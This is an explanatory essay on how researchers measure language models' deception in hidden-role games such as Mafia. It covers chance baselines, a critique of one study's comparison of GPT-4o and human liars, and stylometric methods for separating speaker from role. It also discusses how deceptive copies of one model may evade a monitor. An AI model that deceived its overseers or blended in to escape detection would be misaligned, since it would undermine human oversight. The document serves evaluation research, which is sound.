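# Telling skilled deception apart from identical voices when every agent in an evaluation runs on the same model

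## How hidden-role games are used to measure deception

In a hidden-role game, a few players work against the rest and must hide this in conversation. The best known is Mafia, also called Werewolf, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986. The video game Among Us has the same structure. In recent years, researchers have had large language models play these games, mostly in text, to measure how well the models deceive.

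People seldom report their own malicious lies, as Yoo and Kim point out in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, so records of real deception are hard to collect. Hidden-role games avoid this problem because the rules fix who has a reason to lie, and the experimenter knows each player's role before anyone speaks. The secret minority has different names in different games (mafia, werewolf, impostor), but its members can all be called "liars" and the majority "honest players". These labels refer to roles, so a liar may finish a game without saying anything false, and an honest player may accuse the wrong person in good faith.

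### One round of Mafia

Six invented players, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Ewa and Finn, start a game. A moderator secretly gives Dev the mafia role and makes the other five villagers. At "night", while the villagers have their eyes shut, Dev picks Ana, and in the morning the moderator announces that Ana is out. The five survivors talk. Chloe says that Finn has barely spoken. Finn answers that there was nothing to go on yet, and asks why Chloe is in such a hurry to accuse somebody. Dev says mildly that Finn sounded a bit defensive. Ben, Chloe and Dev vote for Finn, while Ewa and Finn vote for Chloe, so Finn, an honest player, leaves the game.

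The next night, Dev removes Ewa, leaving three players. The villagers win if they now vote Dev out. If they vote out a villager instead, only Dev and one villager remain, and the mafia wins because, under the usual rules, it needs only to equal the villagers in number. Dev has survived this long because of one remark that nobody could check and that an honest player might have made sincerely.

Many versions add special roles. The most common is the detective, an honest player who can learn another player's role at night and must then persuade the others to believe it. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce the game to that one problem. Their Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the only night, the mafioso always removes a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three remaining players talk for two rounds and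 then vote once. The result usually depends on whether the surviving villager believes the detective or the mafioso.

### How a language model becomes a player

To use a language model as a player, the experimenter writes a moderator program that prompts the model whenever the player has to act. In Mini-Mafia, the prompt contains the rules, the role's private knowledge, and the full transcript of the discussion so far. The model returns one public message. The program adds it to the transcript that every player will receive and moves on to the next speaker. After the last round, the program prompts each player for a name and counts the votes.

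Programs differ in how they decide who speaks. Mini-Mafia uses a random order. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), players bid to speak on a scale from 0 to 4. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) first has the model choose whether to send a message or wait, then prompts it for the message only if it chooses to send. The prompt also requests short, informal messages with slang, so part of the player's voice comes from the experimenter's instructions.

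The program can send every player's requests to the same model. Ben's and Dev's prompts share the rules, the style instructions and the public transcript, but differ in the name, the role and whatever each player has privately seen or done.

### Who does the detecting

A detector is whoever tries to name the liar, and the detection rate is how often the detector succeeds. The detectors can be the other players, who already vote as part of the game, or an outside reader, usually another language model, that reads the transcript without playing.

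Yoo and Kim found that GPT-4 identified liars in games of Mafia more often than the human villagers who had played them. They took transcripts of the games, replaced the players' names with labels such as P0 and P1, and hid the roles of players who had left. They cut 15 test games off at the end of successive days, which gave 31 partial transcripts, and asked GPT-4 to pick the living player most likely to be mafia. It was right in 45 percent of them. The villagers had given roughly 30 percent of their votes to a liar (the article has 28.83 percent in one place and 30.73 in another).

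The choice of detector can matter even more when models do the voting. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente found that Grok 3 Mini reached 85.7 percent accuracy as the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 50.6 percent, which is about chance. In one game they print, the detective truthfully announces the investigation in the first round. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, first treats the claim as suspiciously bold, then accepts it, but still votes against the detective.

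Evaluators nonetheless tend to infer from either kind of detector that the less often it identifies the liar, the better the liar deceived. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), in which copies of GPT-4o play Mafia, treats an outside reader's accuracy as an inverse measure of deception. This reasoning has some merit, because the transcript contains whatever clues the liar left, and a competent reader who cannot find the liar has presumably found few clues.

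"Competent" carries a lot of weight there, as Costa and Vicente's own model of the game makes plain. They write the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, as

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), *m* stands for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* for the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* for the villager's sensitivity to the gap between them. If *v* is zero, *p* is one half whatever the value of *m*. A brilliant liar and a hopeless one then win equally often. The formula is a simplification, but it predicted the results of role combinations left out of the fitting far better than a flat guess of 50 percent did.

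### Why all the players often run on one model

Hidden-role games can be same-model, where all players run on one language model, or mixed-model, where they run on at least two. Some evaluators use both, including Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) in *QUACK*, which uses a game resembling Among Us. Many use only same-model games, for sensible reasons.

Cost is the plainest reason to run every agent on the same model. Costa and Vicente had ten models and three active roles, which allowed 1,000 combinations. They ran 140 of them at 100 games each, for a total of 14,000 games. At that rate, all 1,000 combinations would have taken 100,000 games, while the ten same-model combinations would have taken only 1,000. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) also left three of the strongest models of the time out of *LieCraft*, a hidden-role game about sabotaging shared missions, because of their price.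 A single model is also simpler to run, with one provider, one prompt format and one version to record.

The scientific reason for using the same model in every seat is that its copies do not differ in general ability. When the models differ, a strong liar can face weak voters, or the liar can be a model that barely follows the rules. Olson and colleagues report that small models (under about 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model) struggled with their game and sometimes announced that they were defectors, the game's word for liars. Using the same model in every seat also lets an evaluator check whether the rules favour one side. Bailis and colleagues did this and found win rates of 40 to 60 percent for all but one of their models, although with five games per model that means two or three wins.

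A model can be good at lying but poor at detecting lies, and a game in which every player runs on the same model combines both abilities in a single score. Players' names and speaking order can also affect how well they do. In Mini-Mafia, players called Bob did about 2 percentage points better than players called Diana, and detectives gained about 7 points by speaking last. Results from one model may apply only to that model, which is why *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) recommends that future experiments compare several providers.

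### What guessing alone would achieve

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the chance rate, which is how often random guessing would succeed under the same rules. In a ten-player game with two liars, a reader who must name two players has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs to choose from. Only one pair contains both liars, so a random guess names both with probability 1/45, or about 2.2 percent.

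Naming at least one liar is much easier than naming both. A random guess misses both liars only if it names two of the eight honest players, and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 of the 45 possible pairs do that. The other 17 pairs contain at least one liar, so the chance of naming one is 17/45, or 37.8 percent. A million simulated guesses by Kao and colleagues gave almost the same rates, 2.20 percent for both liars and 37.77 percent for at least one. Raw scores can mislead without these baselines. A reader that finds at least one liar in half of all games is only 12 percentage points better than guessing, while one that finds both in a tenth of games does more than four times as well as chance.

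Small changes in the rules move these figures a good deal. The table gives some that follow from the same kind of counting.

| Game and task | Chance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 players, 2 liars: name both with two guesses | 2.2% |
| 10 players, 2 liars: name at least one with two guesses | 37.8% |
| 7 players, 2 liars: name at least one with two guesses | 52.4% |
| 12 players, 2 liars: name at least one with two guesses | 31.8% |
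| 10 players, 2 liars: one guess by an outside reader | 20.0% |
| 10 players, 2 liars: one vote by an honest player | 22.2% |
| Mini-Mafia: the villager's vote | 50.0% |

An honest player does slightly better than an outside reader because the player can rule out their own name. The number of players matters more. Yoo and Kim used human games with 7 to 12 players, averaging just under ten in the test set, but their random baseline always drew two names from twelve. That baseline scored 33 percent on naming at least one liar, which is too low for the smaller games. GPT-4 scored 81 percent on the same measure, above every baseline in the table, but a weaker detector might have looked better than it was.

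Leaks in the transcript can also spoil the comparison. If the text reveals that a player voted out on the first day was mafia, any reader can name one liar without detecting any deception. Yoo and Kim hid those roles for that reason.

LieCraft's scoring accounts for luck by making random accusations worth almost nothing on average. A player with four opponents, one of them a defector, earns 4 points for a correct accusation and loses 1.25 for a false one. A player who accuses at random is right a quarter of the time, and so averages 4 × ¼ − 1.25 × ¾, or about 0.06 points per accusation.

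### Style, voices and roles

Both what players claim and how they write matter to a detector. Stylometry uses statistics, such as the frequency of common words, sentence length and punctuation habits, to attribute a text to an author or a model. For example, "Don't buy it. Finn was way too quiet." and "While I appreciate Finn's explanation, I remain concerned about his silence." make the same accusation, but the contraction and short sentences in the first message and the polite opening clause in the second suggest two different writers.

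Speaker separability is how well one can tell players apart by style alone, whatever their roles. Suppose two honest players, Ben and Ewa, each send a message. Ben writes "I think we should look closely at who has been quiet so far" and Ewa writes "I think we should pay attention to who hasn't said much yet". With the names hidden, a reader couldn't tell from the style who wrote which message. Separability between the two is therefore low, even though neither is lying.

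Role shift is the change in a model's wording when it receives the lying role instead of an honest one. For example, suppose the same model plays Finn in both roles and is accused of staying silent. As a villager, it might write "I was quiet because I had nothing to add. Ask me anything." As mafia, it might write "I was listening to everyone. Shouldn't we ask why Chloe accused me so fast?" The deflection is role shift if it appears regularly when only the role changes.

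Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 Mafia games among people, with one model player in each, and trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the messages. It separated the model's messages from the humans' with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines how many of the classifier's labels are right with how many true cases it finds; the maximum is 1.) It separated mafia from villagers with a score of 0.88. The summaries capture topic as well as style, and only mafia players talk at night, so some of the 0.88 may come from what the mafia were discussing. People wrote more than nine tenths of the messages, so this result is mostly about human liars. When every player runs on the same model, the difference between roles can be slight. Across 1,100 Among Us games with Llama 3.2 in every seat, Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, classed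 1.7 percent of impostors' utterances as assertions of fact, such as denials and explanations, against 0.5 percent for honest players.

A low detection rate in a same-model game can result either from skilled lying or from players who all sound alike. In the second case, honest players look as suspicious as liars, so the detector would do badly even against clumsy lies. This possibility is worth taking seriously because copies of one model may share training and habits, as *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) cautions about its own groups of five identical agents.

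## What a low detection rate can and cannot show

Kao and colleagues concluded from a low detection rate that language models deceive better than people. Their study is useful for testing that inference because it compares games among copies of one model with human games played under almost the same rules.

### Copies of GPT-4o and human players

Kao and colleagues ran 35 ten-player games of Mafia, each with two liars, and used GPT-4o for every player. As in *Time to Talk*, each agent chose when to send a message. Each day's discussion lasted two and a half minutes and ended in an open vote. At night the liars had a minute to confer, if both were still in the game, and then removed an honest player.

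The human games come from *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), for which Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The players watched a video and took a quiz on the rules, then played by text under invented names for $2.50 each. The collection has 44 games, typically with nine or ten players and nearly always with two mafia. The mafia won about twice as often as the honest players. Kao and colleagues kept 28 of these games and dropped the other 16, in which people did not vote or had technical trouble.

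GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, served as the outside reader. For each game, it read a transcript up to the end of day 1, then one up to the end of day 2, and so on, and each time named two players as mafia. The 35 model games yielded 111 such transcripts and the 28 human games yielded 87.

The detector named at least one liar in 52.27 percent of the model transcripts and 58.62 percent of the human ones. It named both liars in 8.09 percent and 12.64 percent, respectively. All four figures are above chance, so the transcripts contain clues. Kao and colleagues concluded that the model liars blend in better and therefore deceive more effectively.

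| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one liar | Human games: at least one liar | Model games: both | Human games: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% of 35 | 46.4% of 28 | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% of 35 | 57.1% of 28 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% of 32 | 73.9% of 23 | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% of 9 | 62.5% of 8 | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| All transcripts | 52.3% of 111 | 58.6% of 87 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
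| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

### How much a gap of six points means

Some of the gap arises because the human games had slightly fewer players on average, so a random guess was slightly more likely to be right. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points on the model transcripts and by 18.3 on the human ones, which leaves a gap of about 4 points instead of 6.

The gap also reverses by day 4, although Kao and colleagues describe their result as consistent whatever the day. At that point the detector found at least one liar in 7 of 9 model transcripts and 5 of 8 human ones, and it named both liars more often in the model games. So few games lasted that long that the reversal means little by itself, but it makes the models' advantage hard to call consistent.

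Kao and colleagues report no statistical test. A standard test compares the gap with its standard error, the typical difference that chance alone would produce between samples of this size. If all the transcripts were independent, the standard error would be 7.1 percentage points, so the gap of 6.4 points would be about 0.9 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. The figures are compatible with model liars being anywhere from 20 points harder to find than human liars to 7 or 8 points easier.

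That calculation makes the gap look more significant than it is, because the transcripts are not independent. The day 3 transcript of a game contains everything in its day 1 transcript. In the extreme case where detection succeeds or fails on all of a game's transcripts together, the comparison is between 35 games and 28, and the gap shrinks to half a standard error. Using only the day 1 transcripts avoids this problem because each game counts once. The model liars were 15 points harder to find on day 1, their largest advantage on any day, but that difference is only 1.2 standard errors.

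The choice of detector changes the detection rate by much more than six points. Yoo and Kim drew their test games from the same human collection. GPT-4's rate of naming at least one liar fell from 81 percent to 64.52 percent when they deleted the record of who voted for whom. GPT-3.5-turbo, with the full record and the same instructions as GPT-4, reached only 41.94 percent. These figures are also rough because the sample was small, but better lying cannot explain the lower rates, since the runs used the same human games.

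### Differences between the games besides lying

The human games start at night, so the mafia remove one player, almost certainly an honest one, before anyone can speak in public. The model games start by day, with every player still in. At the end of any day, then, a reader of a human transcript can rule out one more player than a reader of a model transcript. With ten players and two liars, ruling out one honest player raises the chance that two players picked at random include at least one liar from 37.8 to 41.7 percent.

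This advantage should matter most on day 1, when there is little else to go on, and that is also when the human figure exceeds the model figure by the most. Without the day 1 transcripts, the rates are 61.8 percent for the model games and 64.4 percent for the human ones, each about 24 points above its published chance rate.

Silence is another clue that has little to do with lying. In the full human collection, 72 of 421 players never wrote a message, and 69 of those were honest. Many of them were probably killed on the first night, before they had a chance to write. A reader who ruled out the silent players would beat random guessing without recognising any lies. The GPT-4o players averaged 27 messages each, so this method would rarely have worked in their games.

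The model games also had much longer transcripts than the human ones. The models' messages averaged 110 words and the humans' 6, and the models sent nearly four times as many. Multiplying the averages gives about 29,500 words for a model game and 430 for a human one. The detector's accuracy rose as it read more days, which suggests that the extra material helped, so Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that long transcripts had overwhelmed it.

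Their reply rules out that the detector's accuracy drops sharply as the text gets longer, but not that verbosity lowers its accuracy throughout. Each further day also adds votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the extra talk makes its task harder. A single day of a model game runs to roughly 9,000 words, about twenty times the length of a whole human game, so the comparison between early and late days never includes a short model transcript.

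GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4-Turbo is no newer, so results from these liars and this detector are weak evidence about current models. Other comparisons from the same period also disagree with this one. In Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025), in *The Werewolf Among Us*, the honest side won 57.9 percent of 19 games among models but only 37.4 percent of 163 human games. By Kao and colleagues' reasoning, this would mean that models are worse than people at deceiving. But the human games had one round and no eliminations, while the models played several rounds with eliminations, so this comparison is no better as a measure of lying.

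Finally, the model players share one voice and the human players do not. Model-written text does tend to sound alike. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared model drafts, the same kind of drafts after different people had edited them, and texts that people wrote unaided. The unedited drafts were the most alike in style and the unaided texts were the least alike. Personas help only somewhat. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, could recover the model behind an agent from its wording 92 percent of the time, but its assigned persona only 33 percent of the time. (That is still 14 times chance, so copies with different personas are not perfectly identical.)

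Similar voices do not by themselves make liars hard to find, so the fact that every agent sounded the same is not enough to explain the low detection rate.

### A simple model of suspicion

Suppose that a detector gives every player a suspicion score and names the player with the highest. A simple model, which comes from none of the studies above, splits the score into three parts:

suspicion = speaker effect + role shift + noise

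In this formula, the speaker effect is how suspicious a player sounds in any role. Some people are curt or nervous, and readers distrust them even when they are honest. Role shift is the suspicion that a liar's change of wording adds, and it is zero for an honest player. Noise is everything else, such as a chance remark or a misreading by the detector.

Speaker effects are well documented in people. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises an analysis of 247 samples in which judges decided whether speakers were lying. Speakers differed consistently in how honest they seemed, with reliability estimates of 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The estimates for the judges' accuracy were only 0.13 and 0.22, so hardly anyone was reliably good at spotting lies.

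Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that when judges have only a speaker's demeanour to go on, their accuracy depends on whether it matches the speaker's honesty. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* supports this with more than 45,000 judgments of several messages from each speaker. Some messages were easier to judge correctly than others, but no speakers were easier to judge overall. Someone who always seems honest is judged correctly when truthful and wrongly when lying, so judges' overall accuracy for that person is about average. A liar whom nobody suspects in one game may therefore have an honest manner and no particular talent for lying.

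Now take the smallest possible game, with one liar and one honest player. The detector picks the liar whenever the liar's score is higher. If speaker effects and noise both follow a bell curve, the probability of this is

P(liar picked) = Φ( *r* / √(2(*s*² + *n*²)) )

where *r* is the role shift, *s* is the standard deviation of the speaker effect (how much players differ in manner), *n* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. The 2 is there because both players contribute their own variation.

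If the voices are identical, both players have the same speaker effect and it cancels out, so *s* is zero. With noise of 1 and a role shift of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.5/√2), or 64 percent. If the players also differ in manner with a standard deviation of 1, it gives Φ(0.5/2), or 60 percent. Identical voices make the liar easier to find here because the role shift is no longer obscured when an honest player is naturally more nervous than the liar.

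| Two players | Difference in manner (*s*) | Noise (*n*) | Role shift | Liar picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical voices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Varied voices | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Identical voices, noisier reading | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Identical voices, same wording in both roles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Identical voices, honest player shows the same tell | 0 | 1 | 0.5 for both | 50% |

The same holds with more players, as long as the detector cannot learn each person's usual manner. Among people, a liar would need a role shift of about 0.71 to be as easy to detect as a liar with a shift of 0.5 among identical voices.

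In the Mafia games, then, the GPT-4o players' shared voice should have helped the detector. If those liars really were harder to find than the human ones, some other part of the formula must explain why.

More noise is one possible explanation for a low detection rate, given the length of the transcripts. In the example, doubling the noise lowers detection among identical voices to 57 percent, below the figure for varied voices, even though the liar's behaviour has not changed. Research on human lie detection has the same ambiguity. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined whether people do badly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones.

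A low detection rate can also result from a small role shift. A model may write in much the same way whichever role it has, which leaves the reader nothing to notice when it lies. Jonnalagadda and Jones found something similar in their games, where calls to action, such as urging the group to vote, were the most common form of persuasion in every role. But role shift is not always zero. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), newer models guessed a player's side from one message at a time and were right 60.8 to 70.2 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

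### When honest players show the same tells

A liar can also have a noticeable role shift and still go undetected if honest players behave in the same way. In the last row of the table, the liar's behaviour adds 0.5 to the suspicion score, as it does in the first row, but detection falls from 64 to 50 percent because the honest player's score has gone up as well.

Two detector explanations in Kao and colleagues' paper look like cases of this. In one, GPT-4-Turbo accuses Ronny, who was honest, partly for being defensive and for hinting that other players were steering the conversation. In the other, it accuses Elliot and River together because both kept discussing subtle cues and strategy, though only one of them, River, was mafia.

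Kao and colleagues take Ronny's case as evidence of the liars' ability to act like honest players. An equally good explanation is that Ronny, an honest player, acted like a liar. Ronny had drawn votes round after round, which gives an honest player good reason to be defensive and accuse someone else. The detector did name River correctly in both cases, so both count as successes on the measure of finding at least one liar.

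Honest people can look guilty for the same reason. Ibraheem and colleagues trained a model on 39 of their human games to estimate how likely each player was to be mafia. In five games that they checked by hand, mafia players referred to other players 2.00 times each on average and honest players 1.06 times, so naming others is a real but weak sign of being mafia. In one test game, the model gave its highest probability of being mafia, 0.98, to an honest player. That player had kept naming and accusing others, as an honest player who wants to find the mafia might.

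In a group of people, perhaps one or two honest players will react to an accusation in a way that looks guilty, but if every player runs on the same model, they may all react that way. The only way to find out is to observe how the model behaves when it is accused and innocent.

### Whether blending in is a skill

A good objection to all this is that a mafioso whom no reader can tell from a villager has done exactly what the role requires, so it seems unreasonable to mark it down because the villagers run on the same model. People who work undercover also succeed by seeming ordinary, and nobody gives their colleagues the credit for being ordinary.

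The objection also has a practical basis, since a company may deploy many copies of one model together. If one copy works against the company's interests and a monitor cannot tell which, the company has a problem whether that copy deceives skillfully or just sounds like the others. On this view, a game among copies is the right test, since varied players would make it artificial.

Both points are sound, but they concern how detectable liars are in a particular population. Given enough games and the correct chance rate, a detection rate can measure this for a particular set of players, game and detector. How much the model's skill at lying contributes to that rate is a separate question. Similarly, a clerk who steals from a bank will be hard to catch if everybody's accounts are a mess. The bank should worry about that, but it should not conclude that the clerk is a skilled embezzler, and tidying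 the accounts may be enough to solve the problem.

In the two-player game, a detection rate of 50 percent could arise because the liar suppresses a tell, because the model writes the same way in either role, or because the honest player shows the tell too. The rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the first and third predict different results when the liar plays with people or other models. A liar who suppresses a tell should remain hard to detect, while one who went unnoticed because the honest players shared its tell would stand out among players who lacked it. If "skill" is to help predict what a model could do elsewhere, it has to mean only the ability to avoid detection that carries over to other groups of players.

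Wording that never changes with the role is hard to interpret, because it too would stay the same if the other players ran on different models. It may reflect great self-control, or it may mean that the model was hardly deceiving anyone. Kao and colleagues found an example while setting up their games. Their program at first used the word "vote" for both the daytime elimination and the night kill. A mafia agent called Finley mistook the night kill for a daytime vote, and in its written reasoning it singled out Kennedy as suspicious for mimicking other people's questions. Finley was reasoning like a villager because it had lost track of what it was being asked to do. Kao and colleagues then changed the wording to prevent this.

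It is also unclear what a model is trying to do when a prompt assigns it a deceptive role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character without intending to make anyone believe a falsehood. Kao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining everything a mafia player writes as a lie. Ibraheem and colleagues more carefully call a statement a lie only if the speaker does not believe it, and they note that deceptive players may also say true things. A detection rate based on roles alone will count a mafia player's truthful, harmless remark as part of a successful deception.

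To find out what the lying contributes, an evaluator needs to know how often the detector would have named the same player if that player had not been lying. In the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), human judges classed 47 percent of lies as deceptive, but also 39 percent of true statements. Lying itself therefore raised the rate of suspicion by just 8 percentage points, which the 47 percent figure alone doesn't show.

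The Mafia games allow a rough version of this comparison because the detector always named two players. In the model transcripts, it named each liar about 30 percent of the time and each honest player about 17 percent. In the human transcripts, the figures were about 36 and 17 percent. Liars drew clearly more suspicion than honest players in both sets, so GPT-4o was not blending in completely. However, the averages for honest players include many whom nobody had accused, which makes liars easier to tell apart from them. A harder and fairer test would compare the liar with an honest copy of GPT-4o in the same position, facing the same accusations, but the 35 games do not provide one.

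## Measuring how alike the players sound

The simple model of suspicion separates how much players differ in manner from how much a player's wording changes with the role. An evaluator can estimate both from transcripts by training two classifiers on the style of the messages, one to identify the speaker and one to identify the speaker's role. If the speaker classifier does no better than chance, the players probably sound alike. If the role classifier does no better than chance, the liars probably write much as they would if they were honest. This procedure combines methods from several studies of style, but none of those studies ran the whole procedure on a hidden-role game.

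Both classifiers need games in which speakers and roles vary independently. If Dev is the mafia in every game, no classifier can separate Dev's habits from the mafia's. The evaluator should give each player a fixed name, and a fixed persona if the game uses personas, then run many games and deal the roles again for each one.

### Choosing the features

A good style feature depends on how a player writes and as little as possible on the subject. Function words such as "the", "but" and "of" work well because writers need them whatever they are discussing. Short sequences of characters, such as the "n't" in contractions, also help, and average sentence length is an even simpler feature.

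Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, tried to identify people from the prompts they send to chatbots. One of their systems used ten features: average word length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and the shares of punctuation, capitals, digits, very common words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. A newer alternative is style embeddings, where a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts in a similar style, even when their topics differ.

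Ordinary word counts are riskier because they mix style with topic. Roytburg and Ippolito counted short character sequences, as well as words and word pairs with common function words left out. The most distinctive phrases of one of their models, gpt-oss-20b, included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which partly reflect what its agents wrote about. Names cause the same problem in Mafia. If Chloe spends the game accusing Finn, the word "Finn" will identify Chloe's messages. Replacing every name with the same placeholder removes that clue.

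A single word can also produce what looks like a general tendency. In their Chinese Werewolf games, Cui and colleagues found that wolves scored higher than villagers on a dictionary of emotionally intense language. Nearly all of the difference came from *tai*, meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Deleting that word cut the difference from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary hits per 100 words. Rerunning a classifier without its most influential features shows whether the result depends on them.

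Game messages may be too short to show much style. *Point of Order* (2025), which trained classifiers to recognise speakers in simulations of civic meetings, kept only utterances of more than ten words. The human Mafia players averaged six words a message, so an evaluator would have to join several messages from the same player and game before classifying them.

The amount of text and the number of candidates both affect accuracy. With 100 candidates, a classifier using the ten features in *PromptPrint* identified the writer 20 percent of the time from five sample prompts per person, and 41 percent of the time from twenty. With 1,034 candidates, the figures were 10 and 18 percent. Speaker accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of players and how much each wrote.

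### Keeping content out of the test

Even well-chosen features reflect some of a text's content, so the split between training and test texts matters. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) shows why. Dietrich had language models analyse 55 political statements, five times each, under the same instructions and with the models' identities removed from the prompts. The task was to name the model family behind each analysis: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral or "unknown", which covered texts from Qwen and Llama.

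Pairs of analyses of the same statement had an average wording similarity of 0.589, on a scale where 1 is identical. When one model analyzed different statements, the average was 0.104. Most of the overlap therefore came from the subject. If analyses of one statement appear in both training and testing, a classifier can succeed by spotting near-copies. Dietrich prevented this by keeping all analyses of a statement on the same side of the split.

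After fine-tuning, T5-base, a small language model, still identified the model family with an F1 score of 0.991. It scored 0.996 with the looser split and 0.978 on 24 new statements. The models' styles therefore remained recognizable despite the shared instructions and the removal of the models' names.

The split mattered much more when training texts were scarce. With about 220 texts, the classifier scored 0.941 under the loose split but 0.866 under the strict one. With about 440, the two scores were almost the same. Many hidden-role experiments have only a few dozen games, so a loose split could make their players look more distinct than they are.

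For hidden-role games, the evaluator should keep all texts from one game together, because its players all discuss the same deaths and accusations. If the games use different maps or discussion topics, the evaluator should also test the classifier on a map or topic that was not in its training data.

No split can remove differences in what the roles have to talk about. Cui and colleagues trained a classifier that separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier separated honest players with special powers, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8 percent accuracy, although nobody in that comparison had a lying role. (They split the texts by message rather than by game, so both figures may be too high.)

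High role accuracy can therefore arise without any deception. To address this, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers in their main analysis. They also adjusted for message length and for the model that wrote each message, and grouped messages by game when calculating margins of error, because messages from the same game are not independent.

### Comparing the classifiers with chance

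If ten players write the same number of messages, a random guess at who wrote a message is right 10 percent of the time. Plain accuracy is misleading when the classifier predicts roles instead of speakers. If two of the ten are liars, a classifier that labels every message "honest" is right 80 percent of the time, even though it can't tell liars from honest players. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on liars with the accuracy on honest players, which gives that classifier 50 percent.

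The evaluator can also find out what score luck alone would produce by shuffling the roles among the players of each game, keeping each player's messages together, and then retraining and retesting the classifier. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of scores to compare with the real one.

Some games have no lasting personas, so "Ben" in one game and "Ben" in the next share only a name. There, the evaluator can check whether two messages from one player are more alike than two messages from different players in the same game. *Back in Style* (2026) uses this comparison for simulated customers. It takes the average similarity among a persona's own conversations and subtracts their average similarity to everyone else's. If the result is zero or less, the measure does not distinguish that persona from the others. In Mafia, the messages should come from different days, since a player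 still making the same argument will repeat the same words.

A speaker classifier may also score at chance because it is weak. To check, the evaluator can test it on the same amount of text from players who ought to differ, such as people or different models. If it fails there too, its failure on the copies doesn't show that they sound alike. Kao and colleagues' public transcripts of GPT-4o playing Mafia would be good data for trying these methods, with the human games for comparison.

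Asking a language model whether the voices differ is a poor substitute for training a classifier. In a small sample of Dietrich's texts, Llama 3.3 70B named the right family about 24 percent of the time without examples, no better than guessing at random among the four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70 percent of the time without examples and 99.6 percent after seeing 40 labelled texts, so the styles did differ, but a reader without examples could easily miss the differences.

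### Dividing the variation between speaker and role

Accuracy shows that players differ, but not by how much. To measure the size of the difference, the evaluator can divide the variation in each feature into a part due to the speaker, a part due to the role, and a residual. If every speaker has the same number of messages in each role, the parts add up:

SS(total) = SS(speaker) + SS(role) + SS(residual)

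SS stands for "sum of squares". For the total, the evaluator squares each message's distance from the overall average and adds up the results. The speaker part uses the speaker's average in place of each message, and the role part uses the role's average. Dividing either part by the total gives that part's share of the variation.

Suppose Ben and Ewa each write two messages in each role, with these average sentence lengths:

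| Words per sentence | As villager | As mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 11 and 13 | 13 and 15 |
| Ewa | 7 and 9 | 9 and 11 |

The overall average is 11 words, and the total sum of squares is 48. Ben averages 13 words and Ewa 9, each two words from the overall average, so the speaker part is 8 × 2² = 32. Villagers average 10 and mafia 12, each one word from the overall average, so the role part is 8 × 1² = 8. That leaves a residual of 8. The speaker accounts for 67 percent of the variation, the role for 17 percent, and the residual for 17 percent.

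If Ewa wrote exactly like Ben, the speaker part would be zero and the total would fall to 16. The role's share would then rise to 50 percent, even though both players would still add only two words to their sentences when they are mafia. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the role shift as well as the role's share, especially when comparing a same-model game with a more varied one.

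Small samples also inflate the shares, because any grouping of messages explains some variation by chance. With *k* speakers who do not differ and *n* independent messages, the expected speaker share is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For ten players and 60 messages, that is 9/59, or about 15 percent. Shuffling the labels, as with the classifiers, gives a baseline for real transcripts.

To handle many features at once, the evaluator can use distances between texts, such as the distances between their style embeddings. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gives a suitable formula, which it applies to the effect of prompt wording on models' answers to questionnaires:

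share = (SS(total) − SS(within)) / SS(total)

Here SS(total) is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of texts, divided by the number of texts. SS(within) is the sum of the same quantity calculated separately for each speaker's texts. For Ben and Ewa's sentence lengths, the formula again gives a speaker share of 67 percent.

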